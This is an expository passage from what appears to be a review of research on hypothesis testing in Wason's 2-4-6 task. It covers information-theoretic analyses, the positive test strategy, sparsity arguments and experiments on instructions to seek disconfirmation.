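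By the same measure, positive tests of "increasing by 2" in Wason's task are worth zero bits and random negative tests about 0.59 bits, with numbers from 1 to 20. But a participant cannot use these figures, because Hoenkamp's comparison assumes knowledge of the target rule. Anyone who knew that only 10 per cent of the cases inside a hypothesis fit the target rule would already know that the hypothesis was wrong. The procedure above needs only the participant's own probabilities.

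The chance of being right, which the previous section used, is a natural score for someone who will announce a rule after one more test. With five equally likely rules, 1-4-9 and 2-4-10 are equally good by this score. Each triple sorts the rules into two groups, and the person can name one rule from whichever group remains, so the chance of a correct announcement rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If there is time for a second test, 2-4-10 is the better start. A person who starts with it and chooses the second triple well will be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for someone who starts with 1-4-9. Unlike the chance of being right after one test, information gain reflects this advantage before the second test.

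The fall in entropy can also understate how much a particular answer has taught. If the trusting person tries 2-4-10 and hears yes, the answer rules out three rules that together had 99 per cent of the probability. Yet the entropy falls only from 1.25 bits to 1.00, because the two remaining rules are almost equally likely. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and for this answer it is 6.7 bits. The two measures have the same average over the possible answers, so they always lead to the same choice of test.

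### Announcing a rule is another kind of question

Besides testing triples, Wason's students could also learn something by announcing a rule. Computer scientists who study learning from questions treat these as separate operations. Testing a triple corresponds to what Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls a membership query, a question about whether one case belongs to an unknown set. Announcing a rule corresponds to an equivalence query, a question about whether a proposed set is the unknown set.

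In Angluin's main version, a learner whose equivalence query gets a no also receives a counterexample, which is a case that fits either the guessed rule or the true rule but not both. Wason's task matches the version she calls restricted, which gives no counterexamples. A student who announced "increasing by 2" heard only that it was wrong. A counterexample such as 1-4-9 would have shown the student immediately that the guess was too narrow.

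The information gained from announcing a rule depends on how probable the rule is. With five equally likely rules, announcing one gives 0.72 bits, less than a good triple. But the trusting person assigns "consecutive even numbers" a probability of 62 per cent, so the answer to announcing it is hard to predict. The announcement therefore gives 0.96 bits, slightly more than the 0.95 bits from 3-5-7, the best triple available. Since a wrong announcement carried no penalty, announcing the first guess immediately was a reasonable way to gather information, though it went against Wason's instructions.

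Angluin also describes questions that Wason's students could not ask. In a subset query, the learner asks whether every case in the proposed set belongs to the unknown set: "Does every triple that goes up by two fit your rule?" This tests whether the proposed rule is sufficient. In a superset query, the learner asks the reverse, which tests whether the proposed rule is necessary: "Does every triple that fits your rule go up by two?" One superset query would have shown students who made the usual mistake that their proposed rule was too narrow.

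Her results also show that bisection is not always possible. Suppose each possible rule accepts exactly one of the 8,000 triples. Each "no" answer then eliminates only one rule, so a person may need 7,999 tests. Announcing rules from the list is no faster, even with counterexamples, because the counterexample may be the one triple that the announced rule accepts.

A learner who may announce any set, including sets that match none of the rules on the list, can do much better if the answers include counterexamples. The learner announces the set of all cases that more than half of the remaining rules accept. Any counterexample then contradicts at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner with 32 rules needs at most five announcements. This method fails without counterexamples because the learner cannot tell which rules to cross out.

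### Rules that nobody has thought of

All these calculations start from a list of rules, and rules missing from the list don't affect them. Suppose a student has thought only of "consecutive even numbers" and "increasing by 2". Both predict a no to 2-4-7, so the procedure gives this triple a value of zero and selects something like 3-5-7 instead. But 2-4-7 would get a yes, which would refute both rules. The student has no reason to try it until they suspect that the right rule is not on the list.

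Navarro and Perfors show that if people can think of only some of the plausible rules, the best test depends on whether hypotheses are generally sparse, meaning that they fit fewer than half of the possible cases.

Ginzburg and Sejnowski had handled the missing rules more simply. In their model, a person has one working hypothesis, with probability w, and sometimes one alternative, with probability a. The person assumes that a share r of the remaining rules would accept any given triple, without listing those rules. This is enough to estimate the chance that a triple gets a yes, and from that the value of testing it.

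They distinguish confirmation tests, which a person chooses with only the working hypothesis in mind, from investigation tests, which separate the working hypothesis from the alternative. Each type can be positive or negative. The examples in the table come from their paper and all concern the working hypothesis "even numbers increasing by 2". The gains are calculated from their formulas with a = 0.2, using w = 0.3 for low confidence and w = 0.7 for high confidence.

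| Type of test | Example | Chance of a yes | Low confidence, r = 0.2 | High confidence, r = 0.2 | High confidence, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive confirmation | 6-8-10 | w + (1 − w)r | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Negative confirmation | 1-3-5 | (1 − w)r | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Positive investigation | 8-10-12, to rule out "multiples of the first number" | w + (1 − w − a)r | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
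| Negative investigation | 2-6-10, to try "increasing even numbers" | a + (1 − w − a)r | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

A person who doubts the working hypothesis cannot predict the answer to a positive test of it, so the test provides almost one bit of information. As confidence grows, the person expects a yes, and the same kind of test becomes less informative. It is then better to test a case for which a specific rival hypothesis implies a different answer. If the person also comes to think that most rules accept most triples (a high r), negative tests become more useful. Ginzburg and Sejnowski assume that participants in Wason's task come to think this because they hear yes so often. They therefore predict that people should begin with positive confirmation, then move to negative confirmation and finally to investigation.

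They go further and say that confirmation is better at low confidence whatever the value of r, which seems too strong. With w = 0.3, a = 0.2 and r = 0.6, negative investigation yields one bit by their formulas, slightly more than negative confirmation and clearly more than positive confirmation. The general shift from confirming to investigating is plausible, but when it should happen depends on what the person believes about all the other rules.

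An experiment tested the prediction by giving 20 people the 2-4-6 task with a more detailed record sheet. For each triple, participants wrote down their reason for choosing it, their best guess at the rule, the answer they expected, and how confident they were in the guess and in the expected answer. Participants could announce a rule only once, and eight of them got it right.

Of the 99 triples that participants proposed, 74 were positive confirmations, 12 were negative confirmations and 13 were investigations. Nineteen people used positive confirmation at least once, ten used negative confirmation and five used investigation. On average, participants used investigation later in the session than the other tests, and with higher confidence. Confidence did not differ reliably between the two kinds of confirmation. Two of the eight successful people used only positive confirmation and found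 the rule by repeatedly changing their hypothesis, much like the first student whose record Wason printed.

The order matches the prediction, but the evidence for the explanation is weak. The statistical analysis treated all 99 triples as independent, although the 13 investigation tests came from only five people. Confidence also tends to rise during a session, so a person who ran out of obvious positive tests would show the same pattern even with no sense of how informative each test was. Ginzburg and Sejnowski acknowledge that other explanations could fit their data.

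People seem, however, to be less sure of their first idea than their choice of triples implies. Sixteen of the 20 began with a triple that fitted their hypothesis but expected it to get a no. By the model's formula, people expect a no to such a triple only if they have both low confidence in the hypothesis and a low r. A positive confirmation test is most informative under these conditions.

### The number game with a choice of test

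In the 2-4-6 task, researchers can only guess which rules a person has in mind. A simpler game makes it easier to estimate people's beliefs and then calculate the value of every possible test. Nelson and colleagues used a version of Tenenbaum's number game with 29 students at the University of California, San Diego. The students saw one or more random examples of a hidden rule, as in the original game, but could then test one more number. Afterwards they guessed the rule and estimated the chance that they were right.

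After 81, 25, 4 and 36, the most informative numbers to test were squares the students had not yet seen, such as 49, and 20 of the 29 students tested one of these. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the best choices were 4 and 32, the powers of two next to the examples, and 16 students tested one of them. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the best choices were other multiples of ten, which 21 students tested, and odd multiples of five, which five students tested.

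In other trials the examples, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, suggested a range. The most informative numbers to test were just outside the examples, and most students chose those. About a third tested an unseen number inside the range, which was moderately informative.

Testing 49 is informative even when the rule seems obviously to be "square numbers", because the model of the students' beliefs allows for exceptions, which leaves them unsure that 49 fits. Nelson and colleagues started from Tenenbaum's list of rules and added 50,830 irregular ones, each made by slightly changing an ordinary rule to produce one like "square numbers except 49". The irregular rules together received 60 per cent of the prior probability.

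An earlier report on what appears to be the same experiment came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Nelson and Movellan (2000), in *Active inference in concept induction*, used Tenenbaum's original list of rules, without the irregular ones, and found that information gain "generally fails" to predict what students test. After the numbers 60, 80, 10 and 30, that model gave "multiples of ten" a probability of 94 per cent and "multiples of five" 6 per cent. Both rules accept every multiple of ten, so under that model the 21 students who tested one could learn nothing from it. Only the five who tried an odd multiple of five had chosen a good test, whereas under the revised beliefs all 26 had.

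Changing the assumed beliefs until people's choices look sensible could make almost any behaviour seem rational, but Nelson and colleagues had some independent evidence for their change. Nelson and Movellan had asked 81 other students to rate how likely various numbers were to fit a rule. For unseen numbers inside the range of the examples, the ratings averaged 72 per cent. In the original model such numbers were certain to fit, so it left out doubts that people did have. It is less clear how much probability the model should assign to those doubts. Nelson and colleagues had only begun to explore other settings of the model, and they described their results as preliminary.

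The experiment also cannot show that students were trying to maximise information. The researchers calculated which numbers a person would test if they always chose the unseen number most likely to fit the rule. On many trials, this confirming strategy was almost as informative as the best possible one. When both strategies lead to testing 49, a student who tests 49 could be following either.

By the same reasoning, the judgment that 8-10-12 is worthless in the 2-4-6 task is too strong. The triple has some value for someone who also suspects a limit on the size of the numbers, as in "consecutive even numbers below ten", so testing a few such triples can be reasonable.

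### Experiments in a richer world

More recent studies let people build their own test cases from a much larger set of possibilities. Many use tasks based on Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues had 30 people play a computer version. The scenes were made of cones in three colours and three sizes, and the rules included "there's a red", "they're all the same size" and "a blue touches a red". For each of ten rules, participants saw one scene that followed it and built seven more, learning after each one whether it followed the rule. They then judged eight further scenes, half of which followed the rule.

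On average they judged 66 per cent of these scenes correctly, when guessing would give 50. They were right about 76 per cent of the scenes that broke the rule but only 57 per cent of those that followed it, so they accepted about 40 per cent of the scenes when they should have accepted half. People would make this mistake if their rules were too narrow, though they may just have been cautious. Bramley and colleagues also found that a model that builds rules from the features of a positive example fitted people's judgments better than one that composes rules freely and then checks them. If people work this way, the first example strongly affects which rules they consider, and so which tests look informative.

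Children seem to come up with more varied rules than adults. *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023) compared how 54 children, about nine years old on average, and 50 adults used experiments to find hidden rules. The children built more elaborate tests and proposed much more complex rules, but they found simple rules less reliably. *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (2022) used a different task, about the masses of objects and the forces between them, and found that people learned more when they could act on the objects than when they only watched.

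Two computer models more directly test the idea that people weigh up a few rules and choose experiments that distinguish between them. The first, in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), keeps a small set of rules written in ordinary words. After each answer, a language model rewrites the rules that fit the evidence worst. The program then considers several possible scenes and builds the one with the highest expected information gain about its current rules.

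This program played the same ten games as Bramley's participants. A version that treated every rule as exact judged 6.55 of the eight final scenes correctly on average, compared with 5.26 for people. A version with fuzzy rules, which a few scenes could break by chance, scored 5.35. The fuzzy version also explained 57 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy across the different rules and kinds of scene, compared with 10 per cent for the exact version. People may therefore treat a contrary answer as a possible exception, even in a game whose rules have none. Each answer would then be less informative to them than it is in the error-free calculation.

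Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues extended this approach in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026). Their model predicted people's judgments in the Zendo task better than a Bayesian model that other researchers had built specifically for that task. As their model was given more computing power, its match to people's judgments first improved and then worsened, as one would expect if people consider only a few rules at a time.

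Both comparisons concern the judgments people made at the end of a game. They do not measure whether each scene a person built was the most informative one available, so they are stronger evidence that people work from a short list of rules than that people choose the best test for it.

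## When testing expected cases is a good strategy

Wason built the 2-4-6 task so that positive tests of the obvious guesses would never fail. In many other situations, positive tests are the quickest way to discover that a hypothesis is wrong, and several researchers have argued that this makes them a sensible habit. Their arguments rely on three mathematical results, whose assumptions mostly do not hold in Wason's task.

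### Rare phenomena

Klayman and Ha asked whether a positive or a negative test is more likely to refute a hypothesis when a person does not know how the hypothesis relates to the target rule. The chance that a positive test will refute it, z+, is the share of cases inside the hypothesis that break the target rule. The chance that a negative test will refute it, z−, is the share of cases outside the hypothesis that fit the target rule.

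A person cannot know z+ or z− in advance, but may have a rough idea of t, the share of all cases that fit the target rule, and h, the share that fit the hypothesis. These four quantities are connected, because there are two ways to count the cases that fit both rules:

1. Take the cases inside the hypothesis and remove the false positives. This leaves h × (1 − z+).
2. Take the cases inside the target rule and remove those that the hypothesis misses. This leaves t − (1 − h) × z−.

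Setting the two expressions equal and solving for z+ gives:

z+ = 1 − t/h + z− × (1 − h)/h

People are unlikely to take a hypothesis seriously if they believe it predicts far too many cases or far too few. Klayman and Ha therefore assume that the hypothesis is about the right size, so that t and h are both equal to some share p. The equation then becomes:

z+ = z− × (1 − p)/p

When p is below one half, a positive test is more likely to refute the hypothesis than a negative one. If the hypothesis and the true rule cover the same number of cases, the hypothesis has as many false positives as false negatives. But fewer cases fit the hypothesis than don't, so false positives make up a larger share of the cases that fit than false negatives do of the rest.

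Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis about who has it picks out 100 people, 50 of them correctly. The table shows, for each group, the chance that checking one person at random will refute the hypothesis.

| Whom the doctor checks | People in the group | Errors among them | Chance of refutation | Error revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the hypothesis says is ill (positive test) | 100 | 50 | 50% | false positive |
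| Someone the hypothesis says is healthy (negative test) | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% | false negative |
| Someone known to be ill | 100 | 50 | 50% | false negative |
| Someone known to be healthy | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% | false positive |

On average, the doctor would need two positive tests to refute the hypothesis, but nearly 200 negative ones.

In the last two rows, the doctor already knows whether the person is ill and checks what the hypothesis predicts about them. Klayman and Ha include checking known cases of the disease in the positive test strategy because it also concentrates on cases that have the property of interest. Checking known cases finds the false negatives that ordinary positive tests miss, and in this example it finds them 99 times as often as negative tests do. A person who uses both methods can therefore discover that a hypothesis is too broad or too narrow without searching through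 the 9,900 people.

Wason's students could propose triples, but they could not ask the experimenter for another triple that fitted the rule. With numbers from 1 to 20, a triple chosen at random from those that fitted the rule would have refuted "increasing by 2" in 1,124 of 1,140 cases, about 99 per cent.

### When the advantage disappears

Positive tests have the advantage only when p is below one half. Klayman and Ha think this is usual, and they cite schizophrenia, which affects less than 1 per cent of people. They add that when something is very common, people tend to ask about its absence instead. If 80 per cent of a population had a disease, researchers would try to explain immunity, the minority case. Klayman and Ha also gave stars with planets as an example of a minority, but astronomers now think that most stars have planets. If 80 per cent of stars had them, a negative test of a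 right-sized hypothesis would be four times as likely to refute it as a positive one.

The better choice of test also depends on the size of the hypothesis. If the target rule covers less than half of all cases, positive tests are still better for a hypothesis that is somewhat too large, provided the hypothesis also covers less than half. For a hypothesis that is too small, the better choice depends on the values of z+ and z−.

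The calculation also assumes that people pick their tests at random from inside or outside the hypothesis. A doctor who suspects that the hypothesis is too narrow would start with people who are predicted to be healthy but have nearly all the risk factors. A well-chosen negative test can therefore be much better than the 0.5 per cent figure suggests.

Finally, one kind of error may matter more than the other. Klayman and Ha describe a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about turning away a good one. Positive tests suit this director because following up the people hired reveals the bad choices. With a serious contagious disease, missing a real case is worse than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

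Negative tests can also risk bad outcomes. A university admissions panel can easily see how the students it admits turn out, but to test its judgment of the applicants it rejects, it would have to admit some of them, and it expects them to do badly. Klayman and Ha, who take this example from Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, point out that a panel that learns only from the students it admits may make its criteria stricter and stricter without noticing how many good applicants it turns away.

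### Many possible rules, few of them in mind

Klayman and Ha's result concerns a single hypothesis. Navarro and Perfors consider a person who wants to find the right rule among many but can keep only a few in mind. The best test is a case that fits half of the remaining rules, as the previous section explained. This person cannot look for such a case directly because most of the rules have not occurred to them.

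If the rules are sparse, a case picked at random will fit far fewer than half of them, so the answer will usually be no and will eliminate few rules. The person can learn more by choosing a case that fits the rules they have in mind, because more rules will then predict a yes and the split between yes and no will be closer to even. Navarro and Perfors show that this works even if the person doesn't know how sparse the rules are, as long as the average rule accepts fewer than half of the cases.

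The next table shows the size of the effect, as approximate gains in bits, when a person has seven rules in mind and each of the other rules has a 20 per cent chance of accepting any given case. A case that all seven rules accept may not exist, so the second column shows the most that positive testing could achieve.

| Rules still possible | Gain if all seven accept the case | Gain if all seven reject it | Best number of the seven to accept |
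|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.70 | seven |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.65 | seven |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.56 | seven |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | four |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | three or four |

The advantage is small at first, because seven rules out of 128 hardly affect the split. It grows as the person eliminates rules, until about 19 are left. After that, too many of the remaining rules predict a yes for any case that all seven accept, and the person should look for a case that divides the seven. Navarro and Perfors conclude that the preference for positive tests should weaken as a person gets closer to the answer. They note that this agrees with a 1978 study by Clifford Mynatt and colleagues, in which seeking confirmation first and disconfirmation later was more effective.

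Perfors and Navarro simulated this situation with 128 random rules, 50 possible cases and an average sparsity of 20 per cent. The simulated learner kept seven rules in mind and replaced each one when an answer refuted it. Positive testing eliminated rules faster than negative testing, and almost exactly as fast as the best strategy for a learner with that many rules in mind. But a learner who tried to divide the seven rules in half was slightly more likely to have identified the right rule after a given number of tests. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against relying on negative tests, but only weak evidence for preferring positive tests to a deliberate comparison of the rules in mind.

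The result also depends on people's rules being sparse. Among the number rules that at least two of Perfors and Navarro's 16 participants listed, 83 per cent covered a fifth or less of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Even numbers and odd numbers, which were among the most popular answers, cover exactly half, so they just fail to be sparse. Navarro and Perfors also cite a 1982 study in which people suggesting causes for a car's faults preferred sparse explanations, and those who knew more about cars gave sparser ones.

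Navarro and Perfors also assume that people remember the answers and never adopt a rule that an earlier answer contradicts. An answer can then eliminate a rule before the person has thought of it. Wetherick had objected to calling this falsification when a student did not intend it, but for Navarro and Perfors the intention makes no difference, since the rule is eliminated either way. They suspect that forgetting some answers at random would slow every strategy down without changing which one is best.

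### Rules that predict a single next event

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, proved a stronger result for a narrower situation. Their hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that each predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. Each hypothesis therefore accepts only one case, which is the most extreme form of sparsity. Austerweil and Griffiths showed that, under these conditions, testing the event predicted by the current hypothesis maximizes both expected information gain and the chance of falsifying that hypothesis.

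For example, suppose someone sees a sequence that begins 2, 4 and gives "add two" a probability of 50 per cent, "double" 30 per cent and "square the last number" 20 per cent. These rules predict that the next number will be 6, 8 and 16 respectively. The person can ask whether one number of their choice comes next.

| Number asked about | Chance of refuting "add two" | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
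| 6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.88 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0% | 0 |

Asking about 6 refutes "add two" if any other rule is right, while asking about 8 refutes it only if "double" is right, so asking about 8 can never be more likely to refute it. Asking about 6 is also the most informative choice, because no other number's probability of coming next is closer to one half. Even a yes to 6 is very informative, because it eliminates both rivals.

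The argument that people behave rationally in this situation needs two psychological assumptions: people's predictions of the next event agree with Bayesian inference, and people test the hypothesis they consider most probable. Austerweil and Griffiths ran four experiments to support these assumptions. In the first two, a simple Bayesian model captured people's predictions about number sequences. In the other two, changing how probable the hypotheses were beforehand changed which ones people chose to test.

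The evidence for the second assumption is less secure than the proof. FORRT's *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, a student project in a collection that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. The student did not find that changing the prior probability of the rules changed which hypotheses people tested. But the project was not a straightforward replication, and the atlas records its outcome as "uninformative".

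### Why Wason's task is an exception

The target rule in Wason's task does describe a minority of cases. With numbers from 1 to 20, 14 per cent of triples are in increasing order, and Klayman and Ha put the share at about one in six for a large range of numbers. What fails is the assumption about size. "Increasing by 2" covers only 16 triples, or 0.2 per cent, so it is about 71 times too small. Putting these figures into the full equation gives:

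z+ = 1 − 0.1425/0.002 + 0.1408 × 0.998/0.002 = 1 − 71.25 + 70.25 = 0

The other figure, z−, is 14 per cent, so negative tests are clearly better here.

The assumption about size also affects what a person should conclude from a yes. If a hypothesis is exactly the right size and has no false positives, it has no false negatives either, so it must be correct. Someone who is sure of the size can therefore treat a long run of yeses as strong evidence for the hypothesis. In Wason's task, the same reasoning leads people to announce the wrong rule.

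Navarro and Perfors's result fails for another reason. They assume that the rules are independent, so that whether one rule accepts a triple is unrelated to whether another does. But the rules that 2-4-6 suggests are mostly nested inside one another, so a triple that fits the narrowest usually fits the rest. In the running example, all five rules accept any triple that fits "consecutive even numbers", so testing such a triple is less informative than testing a random one, even though all five rules are sparse. Students who announced a wrong rule heard no to only 4 per cent of their triples, whereas Perfors and Navarro think Wason's task suits positive testing because there are so many plausible rules that a learner will hear no too often.

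Someone who wrongly assumed independence would also become far too confident. In the simulated world of 128 rules, the first triple a person tests would fit about 25 of the 127 rival rules, the first two would both fit about five, and the first three would all fit only about one. After five yeses, the person could be 96 per cent sure of the rule they had in mind. But in the 2-4-6 task, five yeses to triples of consecutive even numbers rule out none of the five rules.

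Austerweil and Griffiths's proof does not cover Wason's task either, because each rule in that task accepts many triples. When every rule predicts a different next number, a yes to one prediction refutes all the other rules, but a yes to 8-10-12 leaves every rule that accepts that triple possible.

### Do people adjust to how common the cases are?

If people favour positive tests because these are informative, they should use them less when hypotheses are less sparse. Hendrickson, Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing*, tested this with a game based on Battleships. They analysed the choices of 501 people recruited online, who had to work out where five rectangular ships lay on a grid of 400 squares. Players could ask for a random hit, ask for a random miss, or pick a square themselves. The ships covered between 10 and 90 per cent of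 the grid, depending on the group, so each possible arrangement was a hypothesis of known sparsity.

Players with larger ships asked for fewer hits and more misses, as the theory predicts, but they still asked for too many hits. When hits and misses each made up half of the grid, about 71 per cent of the requests for random squares were for hits. According to the researchers' fitted line, players still asked for hits nearly half of the time when hits made up 90 per cent of the grid, although a miss would have been much more informative.

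Asking for a random hit corresponds to asking Wason for another triple that fits the rule, which his students could not do. Picking a square is closer to proposing a triple. The researchers estimated how likely each chosen square was to be a hit, given what the player already knew. Players picked squares that were more likely to be hits than a random square when the ships were small, and less likely when the ships were large. In both cases this brought the chance of a hit closer to one half, where the answer is most informative, but not all the way there.

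Players also picked squares themselves more often towards the end of a game. By then only a few similar arrangements were left, and a well-chosen square could distinguish between them better than a random hit or miss. This agrees with Navarro and Perfors's prediction that people should eventually stop favouring positive evidence and start comparing the remaining possibilities.

Players of this game could see how much of the grid the ships covered. *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014) used a more abstract task. Participants sorted 64 drawings of plankton, which varied in colour, ring size and number of arms, as rich or poor in an invented substance. They knew that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the plankton were rich, and they could ask the computer to label either a random rich one or a random poor one.

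The 25 and 75 per cent versions are the same problem with the names swapped, so someone interested only in information should favour the rarer kind in both. People tended to do so, although the most common approach in every group was to ask for equal numbers of each kind. Overall, people still slightly preferred the rich plankton, which made up 52 per cent of all requests.

The shift towards the rarer kind was statistically reliable only in trials with nearly perfect scores. Perhaps only people who understood the task well adjusted their requests, or perhaps better requests led to better scores. The researchers also excluded 121 of the 301 people who finished, many because they had asked for no labels, so the results come from a fairly attentive group.

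Klayman and Ha mention an earlier hint of the same sensitivity. In a 1983 study by Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok, people who wanted to find out whether someone had a personality trait favoured questions to which a person with the trait would answer yes, but only when the trait was extreme, such as "extremely polite" as opposed to "on the polite side". An extreme trait probably covers a narrower range of behaviour, and positive tests have the greatest advantage when the range is narrow.

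Together these studies count against the idea that people seek positive cases blindly. But people in both 2014 experiments knew how common the positive cases were, whereas Wason's students did not know what share of triples fitted his rule. The experiments do not show whether people can recognise such a situation for themselves.

### The dispute over rationality

Perfors and Navarro use "confirmation bias" in the title of *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* to mean the positive test strategy. They defend it only as a way of choosing which cases to test, and they say that giving too much weight to confirming evidence or ignoring unwelcome results is a poor policy even when hypotheses are sparse.

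Klayman and Ha accept that a strategy that works well on average may still be wrong for the problem at hand, and that people can be at fault for not noticing. They describe positive testing as a default that people use when they know little about the particular problem or when it is very demanding. They do not claim that people work out when positive tests are efficient. People may keep using the strategy where it does badly, and because it usually works, they may never learn which conditions make it fail.

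People can abandon the default of testing expected cases, but they seem to need a familiar setting that shows them which error matters. In Wason's original selection task, which Jones and Sugden adapted for their study, people test the statement that every card with a vowel on its front has an even number on its back. They often turn over the even number, which is useless, along with the vowel. They do much better with the statement that anyone drinking beer in a pub must be over 19. Many then correctly check the beer drinkers and the people who are under age.

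Navarro and Perfors reply that no strategy for learning general rules from particular cases can succeed everywhere. They call positive testing "conditionally optimal", meaning the best that a person with a limited memory can do, and suggest forgiving people who follow "an optimal strategy that happens to fail in some cases". This is a good defence of people who have just begun the 2-4-6 task, because they can't tell from the instructions that the obvious guesses are too narrow. If a guess had been too broad, positive tests would have been the way to find out.

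The defence of positive testing weakens as the yeses accumulate, because each yes is evidence that the next positive test will also get a yes. Someone who considers every value of z+ from 0 to 1 equally likely should give the first positive test a 50 per cent chance of failing. By Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula, the chance that the next positive test will fail after n yeses is 1/(n + 2), which is 14 per cent after five yeses and 8 per cent after ten. Unless the person has some reason to think the hypothesis is the right size, the yeses are no evidence that it is broad enough, so negative tests should look better and better by comparison.

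In the 1 to 20 example, a random negative test of "increasing by 2" also has a 14 per cent chance of refuting it, so positive tests seem worse than negative ones only after about five yeses. Wason's students who announced a wrong rule had proposed fewer than four triples on average. By this rough estimate, most of them had not yet relied on positive tests for too long, and their more serious mistake was to announce a rule then instead of going on to negative tests.

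## Does telling people to seek disconfirmation help?

If people in the 2-4-6 task go wrong by announcing a rule before trying any negative tests, the obvious remedy is to tell them to try to prove their rule wrong. Psychologists began testing this remedy in the late 1970s. The instruction often changed which triples people proposed, but it helped them find the rule in only some experiments.

### Following the advice and still missing the rule

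Ryan Tweney and colleagues published four experiments on the 2-4-6 task in 1980. In the first, they told participants to look for triples that would disconfirm their hypothesis. In the second, they introduced the idea of disconfirmation only after a run of confirming answers had led people to believe firmly in a hypothesis. According to Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, these instructions led people to propose more disconfirming triples but not to find the rule more often. Participants did worse in the third experiment, which taught them to consider several hypotheses at each step, a method John Platt had recommended to scientists in 1964 as "strong inference".

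A person can follow the instruction to seek disconfirmation and gain little. Someone who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" might propose 6-4-2, 9-5-1 and 7-7-7, and get a no each time. With numbers from 1 to 20, three negative tests picked at random have only about a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one yes. Even a yes shows only that the hypothesis is wrong. A person who hears yes to 1-4-7 may replace "increasing by 2" with "increasing in equal steps", which is still too narrow, and then have to refute that as well.

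Scientists may need this instruction too. Gorman (1981), in *How Communication and Confirmatory Strategies Affect the Search for Truth*, describes a study in which Michael Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun gave Wason's task to 15 psychologists, 15 physical scientists and 15 Protestant ministers. The only two people who made no errors were ministers, and the scientists returned more often than the ministers to hypotheses that an answer had already refuted. The groups were too small to show that ministers reason better, but the results give no sign that scientific training prevents these errors.

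### When the instruction worked

Gorman's own experiments used New Eleusis, a card game in which players try to discover a secret rule about which card may follow the last one. He put students in groups of four and told half of the groups to test their guesses with cards they were sure would be right. He told the other half to use cards they were sure would be wrong, which are negative tests. Each group worked on four rules, such as "odd and even cards must alternate". A card one higher or lower than the last was correct under all four, so a group that played only such cards could easily settle on a rule that was too narrow.

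In the first experiment the instruction made almost no difference. Groups told to disconfirm played about 20 wrong cards per rule, against 18 for the others, and solved about as many rules. Gorman thought that the procedure had accidentally given the confirming groups evidence against their guesses. Players held a limited hand and had to play 60 cards on every rule. Eventually someone had no card that fitted the group's guess, played one that didn't, and learned, to the group's surprise, that the card was correct.

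In a follow-up, Gorman and his colleagues let players choose any card and stop whenever they were sure. They also added a combined instruction to play correct cards until the group had a guess, then test it with cards that should be wrong. The table gives the number of rules solved by groups whose members worked together.

| Instruction | Limited hands, 60 cards required | Free choice of cards, stop at any time |
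|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 33 of 40 (83%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Combined | not included | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| Disconfirm | 30 of 40 (75%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |

The disconfirming groups' success rate hardly changed between the experiments, while the confirming groups' rate fell sharply. The gap in the follow-up may therefore mainly show that an instruction to confirm does harm when nothing interrupts it. The card game had no group that received neither instruction, so it cannot show how much the disconfirming instruction helped.

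Two studies of individuals trained people to disconfirm, to confirm or to use no particular strategy on the 2-4-6 task. In *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984) found that those who learned to disconfirm succeeded significantly more often. Gorman and Gorman (1984) found the same in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies*. Participants who succeeded had deliberately looked for falsifying answers and obtained more of them.

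Gorman and Gorman attribute the contrast with earlier failures to not telling participants whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. This makes sense, because when an experimenter rejects wrong announcements on the spot, people who never use a negative test still learn that their rule is wrong, as many of Wason's students did. Without that help, they can discover the mistake only through their own triples. However, all of Gorman and Gorman's participants had to wait for the verdict, so the explanation relies on a comparison with other people's experiments. Klayman and Ha infer from the study that people test more widely when they have enough opportunities and no pressure to evaluate their hypothesis quickly.

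The benefit disappeared when Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, used a broader rule, "the three numbers must be different". Participants told to seek disconfirmation tried more triples that conflicted with their hypotheses, but they did not get the answers they needed and were not significantly more successful than the others.

About 86 per cent of triples made from the numbers 1 to 20 fit this rule, so a person can refute one narrow guess after another without ever being told that a triple does not fit. Someone who then concludes that any three numbers will do has a hypothesis that is too broad. Every triple fits that hypothesis, so no negative test of it is possible. Only a positive test, such as 5-5-8, can refute it. Telling people to propose triples that should not fit their hypothesis counters the typical mistake in Wason's task, but it cannot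 correct this one.

### Answers that may be wrong

The instruction also depends on people believing a contrary answer when they get one. *How the possibility of error affects falsification* (Gorman, 1986) reports an experiment in which groups of four tried to work out two related rules after being told that up to 20 per cent of the answers might be wrong. The groups told to seek disconfirmation had no advantage, although they had done best in an earlier study with the same rules and no mention of error.

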